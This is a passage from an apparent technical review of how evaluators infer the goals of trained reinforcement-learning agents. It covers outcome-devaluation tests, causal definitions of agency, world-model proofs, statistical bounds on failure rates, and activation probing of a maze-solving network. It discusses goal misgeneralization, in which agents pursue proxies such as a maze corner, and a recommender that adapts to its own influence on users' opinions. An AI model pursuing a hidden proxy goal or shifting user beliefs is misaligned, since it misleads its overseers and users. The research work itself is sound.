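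ToMnet also learned to predict the behaviour of agents that were wrong about their surroundings, without being given a label for "false belief". Its training included reinforcement learning agents that could see only part of their environment and so acted on outdated beliefs. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that a later version, ToMnet+, predicted where an agent wanted to go with over 80% accuracy.

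However, nobody knows what the numbers in the list mean. One of them might represent a liking for coins, a habit of going right, or some combination. If the network was trained only on agents in levels where the coin is always on the right, nothing in that training teaches it to tell the liking from the habit. Its predictions for levels where the coin has been moved could then be wrong for the same reason a human observer's could.

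In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) separate what an agent wants from what it believes. They simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and beliefs about which places are open. Every place is actually open, but pedestrians never go to places they believe are closed. On each trip, the simulator picks a category and a place within it, and the pedestrian takes a route close to the shortest one.

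The team's network receives ten of a pedestrian's past trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and the probability that they believe each place is open. It predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current route, so a researcher can change a preference or a belief in the model and see how the prediction changes.

Doering and colleagues compared the network with an inverse planner that had a prior based on the pedestrian's past visits and a good model of how pedestrians move. With half of the route visible, the network picked the right destination 36.3% of the time and the inverse planner 34.8%. With the whole route visible, the network was right 55.6% of the time and the inverse planner 93.1%. So when the evaluator can simulate how an agent would pursue each goal, a learned predictor may add little and can do much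 worse.

The restriction itself seems to have helped in unfamiliar cases. When the whole route was visible and pedestrians had combinations of beliefs that didn't occur in training, the network was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 43.6% for a similar network that was trained on the same labels but could use all its internal information.

#### Changing a preference or a belief in the model

To test the estimated preferences, Doering and colleagues replaced them halfway through a trip with preferences typical of another category. On the main test set, this raised the predicted probability of going somewhere in the new category by about 15 percentage points. An artificial set of preferences for that category alone raised it by about 34 points. Nearly every pairing of an old and a new category showed a clear increase.

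The beliefs had much less influence. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed reduced its predicted probability by only 1.5 percentage points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians who weren't in the training data. The 1.5-point drop was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance when the team counted each pedestrian once instead of counting every trip. Removing the belief part of the network changed its accuracy by less than one point. In the simulator, a pedestrian who believes a place is closed never goes there, so the network had learned only a weak version of the real rule. One reason is that pedestrians believed at most five of the 24 places were closed, so the network had few examples to learn from.

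These experiments change only the model of the pedestrian, so the researchers also made the same changes in the simulator and checked where the pedestrian would then go. The network's top prediction matched the simulated destination in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of change and the data, and its top five predictions included the destination in 33% to 47%. Picking places at random would give about 4% and 21%, respectively. The network therefore predicts the pedestrian's response to a change better than chance, but it is often wrong.

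This approach is also difficult to use on a trained policy, such as the mouse that goes to the corner, because the evaluator has no labels for its wants and beliefs. Doering and colleagues could teach their network about both because the simulator recorded them. The evaluator could train reference agents on chosen goals and use them as examples, but would have to test those agents first, because a network trained with reinforcement learning may not adopt the goal its trainers intended. The approach also assumes that agents take roughly sensible routes to their goals, which a frozen policy is least likely to do in an unfamiliar environment.

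## Testing whether behaviour adapts when its consequences change

A motor that only turns right can score as well for the goal "right" as an agent that is trying to get there. Changing what turning right leads to can tell them apart. An agent that turns right to get a result should stop when the result is no longer worth having, or when turning right no longer produces it, while the motor will carry on. Psychologists have long used a test like this on animals, and some AI researchers have based a definition of agency on the same idea.

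### Rats, levers and spoiled food

Psychologists call the test outcome devaluation, and its form comes from a rat experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. In a typical version, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it lithium chloride so that it associates the food with nausea. Finally, they give the rat the lever again, without delivering any food, and count how often it presses.

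A rat that now presses less must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that the food is no longer worth having. Psychologists call its pressing goal-directed. If the rat presses as often as before, they call it a habit. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal performs a goal-directed action with the goal in memory and a habit more automatically, and long practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a drink after drinking their fill of it than after drinking their fill of another flavour.

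The experimenters withhold food during the test because the rat could otherwise learn from it. If each press delivered food that the rat associated with nausea, the unpleasant result could suppress even a habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports such a case. Animals previously exposed to amphetamine kept pressing after devaluation while the lever delivered nothing. Once the food returned, those given saline instead of a second drug pressed less.

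Continued pressing could also mean that the devaluation hadn't worked. In the same experiment, the animals visited the food tray less often, so they had evidently gone off the food, and the pressing was a habit. Another check is to use two levers with different rewards and devalue only one reward, since a rat that is merely tired should press both levers less. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats pressed less on the lever whose reward they had just eaten their fill of. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* turns such a comparison into an index:

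(presses for the valued reward − presses for the devalued reward) / (total presses).

A rat that presses 30 times for the valued reward and 10 times for the devalued one scores 0.5, and a rat that presses both levers equally often scores 0.

An evaluator can't easily run this test on the network that steers a mouse through a maze. The training algorithm used the reward for reaching the cheese, but the network never received that reward as an input, so setting it to zero after training doesn't change the network's moves. By the standard used for rats, all of the network's behaviour counts as habit, whether it goes to the cheese or to the corner.

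### A definition based on adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

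The rock is a problem for methods that use only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues argue that the agents-and-devices comparison could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent because its behaviour is accidentally optimal. They also argue that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing its behaviour in terms of a goal can't be much shorter than describing it directly. Their own test works even for a single choice between left and right, if someone can change what the choice leads to.

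#### The mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the ground is icy. It moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and in this model the mouse chooses without seeing it. Its chance of getting the cheese is

go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

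go left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

A mouse that wants cheese should go right, so its behaviour so far looks the same as that of a mouse that goes right out of habit. If the experimenters lower q to 0.1, the two chances swap and the cheese-seeking mouse should learn to go left. It should also go left if they instead lower p to 0.25, so that it usually slips. If they make both changes, it should go right again.

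The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at the original settings. Only its sign affects the best choice, so lowering p from 0.75 to 0.6 reduces the advantage to 0.16 but gives even a perfectly rational mouse no reason to behave differently. An experimenter who made only that change might wrongly conclude that the mouse was acting from habit.

The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left in a single run after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse can't react, because it learns only from earlier runs. Kenton and colleagues use mechanism interventions, which are lasting changes to how the world responds. Here, the experimenters would change q for every run, wait until the mouse had stopped learning, and then see which way it went. The mouse's decision rule, p and q all count as mechanisms, and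 the test is whether changing p or q changes the decision rule.

#### Separating ends from means

The mouse's rule responds to both p and q, although a cheese-seeking mouse cares about position only as a way to get cheese. To show this, the experimenters can cut the link between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese in 90% of runs wherever it ends up. Once the mouse has learned this, they lower p to 0.25. A mouse that wants only cheese has no reason to change its rule, but one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake should start choosing left, because slipping will now usually take it to the right.

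Kenton and colleagues call an influence on the decision rule terminal if it survives a cut like this one but disappears after a second cut, between the decision and its effects. Suppose the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, but its rule still changes whenever the experimenters change q. The rule can't be changing for the sake of the cheese, since no choice helps the mouse get it, so the influence doesn't count as terminal.

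The same idea applies to Keys and Chests, in which an agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. An evaluator could make the chests open without keys and let the agent learn about the change. If the agent collected keys only to open chests, it should stop collecting keys. If it valued keys for themselves, it should keep collecting them, and learn a new way to get them if the old one stopped working.

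The test can also show whether a system is trying to influence something. Researchers had proposed rewarding a content-recommendation system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on how the model was built. If the model was fitted to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, which the designers wanted to avoid.

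### Discovering an agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure that starts without knowing which parts of a system are decisions or goals:

1. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, change one, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, make the two cuts and mark the arrow if it is terminal.
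3. Where a terminal arrow points to a variable's mechanism, label that variable a decision. Where one starts from a variable's mechanism, label that variable a utility, meaning something an agent values for itself.
4. Group the decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, and treat each group as one agent.

For the mouse on ice, the only terminal arrow runs from q to the decision rule, so the procedure labels the choice of direction as a decision and getting the cheese as a utility. It labels position as neither.

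Testing every combination takes many experiments. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are three variables, and each has its own mechanism, so there are six things to control. Even if each had only two settings, observing each one under every combination of the other five would take 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments, and the mouse would have to learn again in many of them. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist but usually require extra assumptions.

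They prove that the procedure gives the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- After any mechanism intervention, every agent adopts a rule that maximises its expected utility in every situation.
- An agent that has several equally good rules always picks the same one.
- Only decision rules can receive terminal arrows.
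- The experimenters can impose any fixed relationship between a variable and its causes.

The assumptions about optimal rules and ties are hard to meet with neural networks. Training may stop before it reaches the best policy, so a network that does not respond to a change may have failed to learn. Training also has no fixed way of breaking ties. When the cheese is always in the corner, seeking the cheese and seeking the corner are equally good, and the random seed can affect which policy emerges. An evaluator who trained one network before a change and another after it could therefore mistake a difference between seeds for an adaptation. Training several networks under each condition would help prevent this.

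Kenton and colleagues give examples that break the first assumption. When a human and a robot share a utility, the procedure wrongly identifies them as one agent. When an agent can affect its own utility only through another agent's response, the procedure may not label its choice as a decision. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions that respond to the available changes, but it may also label some things as decisions that aren't.

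The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they record the mouse's position but not the cheese, the procedure labels position as the utility, because the model has no link from position to cheese that they could cut. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a thermometer designer's goal is correct readings if the model includes whether the readings are correct, and a particular thermometer if it doesn't. Neither description is wrong, but an evaluator who left out the cheese would report that the mouse wants to be on the right, which is a proxy for getting the cheese.

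MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify what makes something a mechanism. One can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for p and q, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them. They also dislike its yes-or-no result and consider the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. Their own measure, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, avoids these problems but doesn't show whether the behaviour would adapt.

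### Why a frozen policy usually isn't an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, a thermostat already on the wall would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They also say that a frozen reinforcement learning policy generally isn't an agent, because it can't adapt, but that the training process is one, because it would have produced a different policy.

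Evaluators usually want to know what the trained policy pursues, and applying the causal test to the training process can mislead them. For example, one network learned to steer a mouse to the upper right corner because the cheese was always there during training. If the cheese had always been in the lower left corner, training would have produced a network that went there instead. An evaluator who applied the test to the training process would therefore conclude that the goal is to get the cheese. But the trained network ignores cheese anywhere else, so the evaluator would miss that it pursues a proxy, reaching the upper right corner.

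Kenton and colleagues accept that including the creation process may be inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. The creation process explains well why the thermostat keeps a room warm. It's less useful for predicting what the thermostat will do after the heater changes, which requires knowing the rule built into the device.

A frozen policy can still respond to what it observes. A network that goes to the cheese wherever an evaluator puts it may only be following a fixed rule for approaching yellow objects. Knowing that rule is enough to predict the network's route through similar mazes. But the rule would not help the network if moving towards the cheese started to push the cheese away, and a test that only moves the cheese would not reveal this.

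Langosco and colleagues use a definition of goal misgeneralization that doesn't require a frozen policy to adapt in this way. An evaluator can therefore say both that a frozen policy competently pursues the corner and that it isn't an agent in the causal sense.

#### Actors and critics

Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to a simple actor-critic system, in which the critic estimates the reward for each possible action. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for its action, and the critic's utility depends on how accurately it predicts the reward. The actor only follows the estimates, so it has no reason to respond to a change in what its actions do unless the critic changes too. The critic does respond to such a change, so the method finds two agents with different goals. A model that leaves out the critic describes the same system as a single agent pursuing reward.

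This result fits the finding that the actor and critic in CoinRun learned different proxies. It isn't enough to predict which proxies they would learn, because it covers what training pushes each part towards, not what either part ended up doing.

### Three ways to change the consequences

Evaluators can change the scene for a frozen policy, let a policy with memory adapt to the change during an episode, or retrain a policy after the change. These tests can look alike, but they measure different things.

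| Test | What can adapt | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the scene for a frozen policy | Nothing, though the policy sees the new scene | Which goal predicts its existing behaviour in new situations | Simulator time and a list of candidate goals |
| Let a policy learn within an episode | Its memory, while its parameters stay fixed | Whether it changes its actions to reach the same result | A policy trained to cope with such changes |
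| Retrain under the new consequences | Its parameters | What the training process tends to produce | A full training run for each change and random seed |

Reversing an agent's controls can mislead an evaluator about its goal. Suppose a policy learned to reach the coin in the five-cell corridor with ordinary controls. The evaluator puts the coin in cell 1, starts the agent in cell 3, and reverses the controls so that pressing "left" moves it right. If the agent presses the button it learned to use for its goal with probability 0.9 at each step, it presses "left" twice with probability 0.81 and ends up in cell 5. An evaluator who assumed that the agent had adapted to the new controls would count this as 81 to 1 evidence for "right end" over "coin", although the agent is pursuing the coin.

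#### Learning within an episode

Now suppose the designers had trained a policy with memory in corridors where the controls were reversed at random from one episode to the next. Its parameters are frozen, but it can tell from its first press whether the controls are reversed. With the coin in cell 1 and the controls reversed, an agent pursuing the coin presses "left", moves to cell 4, and then presses "right" until it reaches the coin. An agent pursuing the right end presses "right", moves to cell 2, and then presses "left" until it reaches cell 5. If neither makes any other mistake, each arrives after four presses. The evaluator can ignore the first press and infer the goal from the rest.

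This is better evidence of a goal than moving the coin, because the agent has to give up an action that stopped working and find another way to the same place. But an agent that keeps pressing "left" might want cell 5, or might not have noticed that the controls changed. To tell which, the evaluator can reverse the controls with the coin in cell 5, where both goals require the same adjustment. An agent that fails there lacks the skill to adapt, so its behaviour in the other test is little evidence of its goal. This check has the same purpose as counting a rat's visits to the food tray.

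With such a policy, an evaluator could try to repeat the rat experiment by letting the agent discover in one room that coins now lower its score, then watching whether it goes to a coin in the next room. This would work only if the agent could observe its score and had experienced similar reversals in training, because a policy that had never needed to use its score would probably ignore it.

Whether such a policy is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense depends on what we treat as a mechanism. They analyse a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms", and receives a reward each time. Its program never changes, but its later choices depend on earlier results. If we treat each choice as a new run and each arm's chance of giving a reward as a mechanism, the algorithm adapts and counts as an agent. The corridor policy could also qualify if we treat each press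 as a run. This partly supports MacDermott and colleagues' objection, since if we treated the entire episode as one run, we would see only a fixed rule that maps past observations to actions.

#### Retraining

Retraining gives the policy the best chance to adapt, but it may also change the policy's goal. If a retrained corridor agent learns the reversed controls and goes to the coin, this doesn't show that the original agent was pursuing the coin.

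This test is better suited to evaluating a training method than a single trained policy. For example, a developer might want to know whether the method produces coin-seeking agents in corridors with different controls and coin positions. They would need to retrain several agents for each change, then test each one as a frozen policy to see what it learned to pursue.

### What adaptation reveals about a model of the world

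Some agents can adapt without retraining because they already know what has changed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there immediately, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

Suppose an observer knows what an agent wants and can see its best choice under a large set of changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the type they study, the observer can then reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility, including variables the agent can't see. Any agent that adapts perfectly to all these changes must therefore have learned that model, at least in the sense that its policy contains the same information.

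The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether some cheese is on the left or the right. The cheese is normally on the right with probability q, which the observer doesn't know. The observer announces that, with probability r, someone will now put the cheese on the left regardless. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − r)q, so as r increases, the agent should guess "right" until this drops below one half. If it switches at r = 0.44, then q = 0.5/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.9. Amin and Singh's experimenter used gambles in a similar way to measure how much an agent values a state.

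The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. When an agent's regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

The result requires an agent that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment and an observer who knows the agent's utility function. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as guessing where the cheese is. This excludes the mouse on ice and every maze in which the agent moves. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended to such tasks. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here refers to decisions that affect utility through the environment.

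#### Varying the goal instead of the environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the agent's instructions. They study policies that take a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one". The depth n of a goal is the number of such steps. They assume that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that its rules do not change.

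They prove that the policy then determines the probability P of every transition between states to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.75, such as the mouse's intended move, and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.09 if the agent can handle goals of depth 50 and at most 0.03 if it can handle goals of depth 500. An agent that pursues long sequences of goals well must therefore have learned a lot about what its actions do, however its designers trained it.

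In this method, the evaluator offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it attempts. To estimate how slippery the ice is, the evaluator could ask the mouse to make 20 moves and to signal at the start whether it will try to slip at most k times or more than k times. If the mouse slips on a quarter of its moves, it has a 59% chance of slipping more than 4 times and a 62% chance of slipping at most 5 times. A mouse that knows how often it slips would therefore choose "more than k" for k = 4 and "at most k" for k = 5. The evaluator could then infer that it expects about five slips in 20 moves.

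Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals. They also proved that no such method can work for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can act optimally without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

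Adapting to a new goal requires different knowledge from adapting to a changed environment. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It needs that knowledge to adapt when someone changes one of the events directly. An agent that follows a wide range of instructions may therefore still fail when its environment changes.

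#### What the proofs leave open about the goal

Richens and colleagues infer a model of the world from a policy and a goal. They describe this as the missing side of a triangle, whose other two sides are planning, which produces a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. An evaluator with a simulator already has a world model and wants to know the goal, so these proofs solve a different problem.

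Knowing that an agent has an accurate model doesn't narrow down its goal much. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to work out good choices for any utility function that depends on the model's variables. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner could both have a perfect map of the maze. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a model, not how the agent uses it. The theorem also doesn't show what an instruction-following policy would pursue if it received an unclear instruction.

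Varying the conditions can still rule out some goals. In the guessing game, an agent that wants to guess wrongly would start with "left" and switch to "right" once r passed 0.44. An agent that wants to guess correctly would not make this switch for any value of q, because raising r only makes "left" more likely to be correct. An evaluator who sees the switch can therefore rule out the goal of guessing correctly without knowing where the cheese usually is. But this works only because the agent knows r, and a maze policy whose only input is the current screen cannot detect that the evaluator has changed the odds.

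## Checking the verdict and its likely errors

A verdict such as "this agent goes to the corner" can be wrong even if the evaluator ran every test correctly. For example, the agent's real goal may not have been among those the evaluator considered, or the tests may have left out conditions the agent will meet in use. Most of these errors leave signs that the evaluator can look for before reporting a verdict.

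### The agent's goal was not on the list

Comparing a list of goals produces a winner even if the agent's actual goal isn't on the list. One sign that it's missing is a low score for every listed goal. This can happen with MacDermott and colleagues' measure when the evaluator hasn't recorded the variable the agent is trying to affect. Another sign is a goal that predicts well in the first test and badly in the next, as "yellow things" did when Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the red line to green. Their later explanation, that agents find objects through one colour channel, doesn't fit every agent either. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem. They suggest it may have learned the line's shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

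The simplest precaution is to hold back a few changes until the end, write down what the best-supported goal predicts for them, and then run them. Another precaution is to test many more objects than the list of goals seems to require.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 108 agents that they had trained to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They made 24 objects, including some in a colour and shapes that no agent had met in training. They then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first. From these choices they gave each object a score, so that

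P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. A's score is then 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, so the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. If it doesn't, no set of scores can describe its choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

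This method can reveal preferences that an evaluator wouldn't have listed. When Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, they found that training on one feature sometimes changed how much agents valued another. They also found that shape usually influenced choices more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested chose by colour. An evaluator therefore can't assume that maze agents in general prefer one or the other. The scores apply only to objects, so an agent heading for a particular part of the maze would just seem to have weak or inconsistent preferences.

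### The change made the scene unfamiliar

An agent that no longer recognises its surroundings may still reach one object more often than another by chance. Signs of this confusion include longer routes, getting stuck, and runs that end in arbitrary places. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore compared each agent's preference with the average length of its episodes. Their trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. When they replaced the red line with a blue one, some agents lost much of their skill, possibly because yellow contains no blue and the line was therefore hard for them to find. One agent did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure colour, so its apparent preference between them means very little.

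A single average can hide or exaggerate this problem. If an agent takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and reaches a 500-step limit in the rest, its mean of 202 steps would make it look worse than random if reported alone, while its median of 4 would make it look perfect. It's better to count failed runs separately, as Brown and Young did with episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps.

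An evaluator can also make a sham change that is just as unusual but doesn't affect any of the candidate goals. If the real test recolours the cheese blue, the sham test could put a blue patch on a wall far from the mouse's route. If the mouse gets lost in both tests, the colour itself is probably confusing it.

How the evaluator makes the change also matters. Atrey and colleagues distinguish between editing an image's pixels, for example by blurring a patch, and editing the game's state and then having the game render the image. Pixel edits can produce scenes the game could never display, and training doesn't determine how a network responds to those. Editing the game's state is safer, though the result can still be unlike anything in training.

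### The agent has several goals

An agent may pursue one goal in some situations and a different one in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes such a network, which Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the upper right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and towards the upper right corner in others.

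They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside its usual region and a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. A mouse that heads straight for the corner can't touch the cheese by accident, so this test doesn't need the baseline used in the gem-and-line tests.

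The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A network that chose at random, with a 71.4% chance of choosing the cheese each time, could produce the same figure, and then nothing about the maze would help predict its choice. Mini and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, using three distances: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps between the cheese and the decision square. The predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes that had not been used to fit the regression. Always predicting "cheese" would be right in 71.4%, so the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

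The network was more likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was short. The effect of the straight-line distance to the decision square is surprising, because a mouse can't walk through walls and should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, while leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered it to 75.9%.

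"Cheese when it is near, otherwise the upper-right corner" describes this network better than either goal alone. We could also describe it as having one goal, in which nearby cheese is worth more than the corner and distant cheese less. Both descriptions predict the same moves, so either works for forecasting. The serious mistake would be to test only mazes with nearby cheese and report that the network pursues cheese.

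When an agent chooses one target in some runs and another in the rest, an evaluator should record the features of each scene and check whether they predict the choice. Mixed goals may be especially common in agents trained in stages. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one object and then on another, and the values learned in the first stage still influenced the agents' choices after the second.

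### The simulator differs from the place of use

A simulator may leave out the detail that an agent relies on. The robot policy that chose its task by camera angle would seem to follow instructions in a simulator where the camera angle always matched the instruction. It would then do the wrong task in a kitchen where the camera was somewhere else.

A detail unrelated to any candidate goal, such as the background, can change the result. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's gem-and-line tests, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike on plain black backgrounds than on textured ones. The researchers trained new agents for the black mazes, so this doesn't show what would happen if one agent moved from one background to the other.

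An evaluator can look for such differences in three ways. The easiest is to vary the simulator's textures, lighting, camera position and delays, and see whether the verdict changes. The second is to feed the frozen policy recordings from the place of use and compare its chosen actions with those in matching simulated scenes. The third is to repeat a few decisive tests in the real setting, though a small test can reveal only large differences. Suppose an agent goes to the corner 95% of the time in simulation. If it does so in only 10 of 20 real runs, the simulator is almost certainly misleading. If it does so in 19 of 20, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

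### The tests missed the condition that matters

A long record without failures can be reassuring, but only about conditions like those in the tests. Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each episode. It then has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n independent episodes without a failure. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. For 3,000 episodes,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

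An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 independent episodes can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives this approximate upper limit.

The bound assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose the 3,000 episodes are 100 runs in each of 30 mazes, and the frozen policy always picks its most probable move. If nothing else in the maze is random, every run in a given maze is identical. The evaluator then has only 30 independent episodes, and the bound is 9.5%.

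The bound also covers only the distribution the evaluator sampled. In the square room where Déletang and colleagues moved a reward, their second agent succeeded in 96.5% of ordinary tests, all with the reward in the south. If the reward were equally likely to be in each quarter, the success rates they measured would average only 61%. More tests with the reward in the south would have made the 96.5% estimate more precise but no closer to 61%.

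We can include the missing conditions in the bound. Let u be the share of episodes in actual use that fall outside the tested conditions. The agent might fail in all of them, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

(1 − u) × 0.001 + u.

If u is 2%, this is about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the untested part. More episodes of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

A better plan is to divide the tests among the conditions that might matter. With 300 episodes in each of ten conditions and no failures, the bound for any one condition is about 1%. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds at once, the evaluator has to raise each to about 1.8%. These bounds are weaker than 0.1%, but they hold even if a condition that was rare in training turns out to be common in use. The evaluator still has to think of the right conditions, which is as hard as thinking of the right goals.

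A claim about a training method also requires a sample of agents. Even if 20 agents trained with different random seeds all have the intended goal, up to 14% of the agents the method produces could have a different one.

### Validation against known answers

The most direct way to check these methods would be to give an analyst agents whose goals somebody else knows, and count how often the analyst names the right goal. Few published studies of agents without language seem to report such a success rate. Déletang and colleagues used a similar design, since they knew how each agent had been trained and assumed that the analyst did not. But they present six worked examples without reporting a success rate.

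Some methods have passed easier tests. When Langosco and colleagues tested Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices comparison, it correctly classified all four types of run, but Langosco's team had written the programs that generated those runs. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm found all three goals in its lava maze, but the expert it observed behaved as the algorithm assumed. In MacDermott and colleagues' experiment with larger goal regions, however, the search favoured a narrower goal than the one they had given the policy.

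A proper test also requires knowing the agent's actual goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. If an agent is trained to reach red crosses and then black diamonds, an analyst who reports that it likes crosses might be right, but would be marked wrong if judged by the latest training goal. When the two training objects shared a feature, Brown and Young's two-stage agents came to value that feature more and the new feature in the second object less. Swapping the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

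One way to test the analyst's verdicts is to use hand-written planning programs, whose goals are certain but whose behaviour is much more regular than a trained network's. Another is to train networks in mazes where every feature varies independently, so that only one goal earns full reward, and have a separate team confirm what each network learned. Some of the agents should have goals that aren't on the analyst's list, to test whether the analyst notices.

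Even a good result would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an analyst tests the method on 20 agents, each pursuing one of four equally common goals, and identifies 18 of the goals correctly. Guessing would get about five right, so the method clearly does better than chance, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 68% to 99%.

An evaluator who knows how an agent was trained can also check the verdict against a prediction based on that training. Brown and Young model an agent with a few numbers, such as how much it values each feature, and simulate how training would change them. They report that this predicts the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training not used to fit the model. If the prediction disagrees with the verdict from behavioural tests, the evaluator has good reason to run more tests. A black-box analyst can't make this check without the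 training history.

### Evidence from inside the network

When a mouse walks past a piece of cheese, its behaviour may not show whether it failed to register the cheese or registered it and went elsewhere. Someone with access to the network controlling the mouse can look at the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from each image. A stronger test is to change these numbers during a run and see whether the mouse takes a different route.

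#### Cheese channels in the maze network

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through their maze network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which the high values followed the cheese's position.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the network's most probable move at the decision square. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the move changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The 11 channels therefore influence the route mainly through the cheese's location. They also seem to carry other information, because otherwise the move should have changed in almost no mazes when the cheese was in the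 same place.

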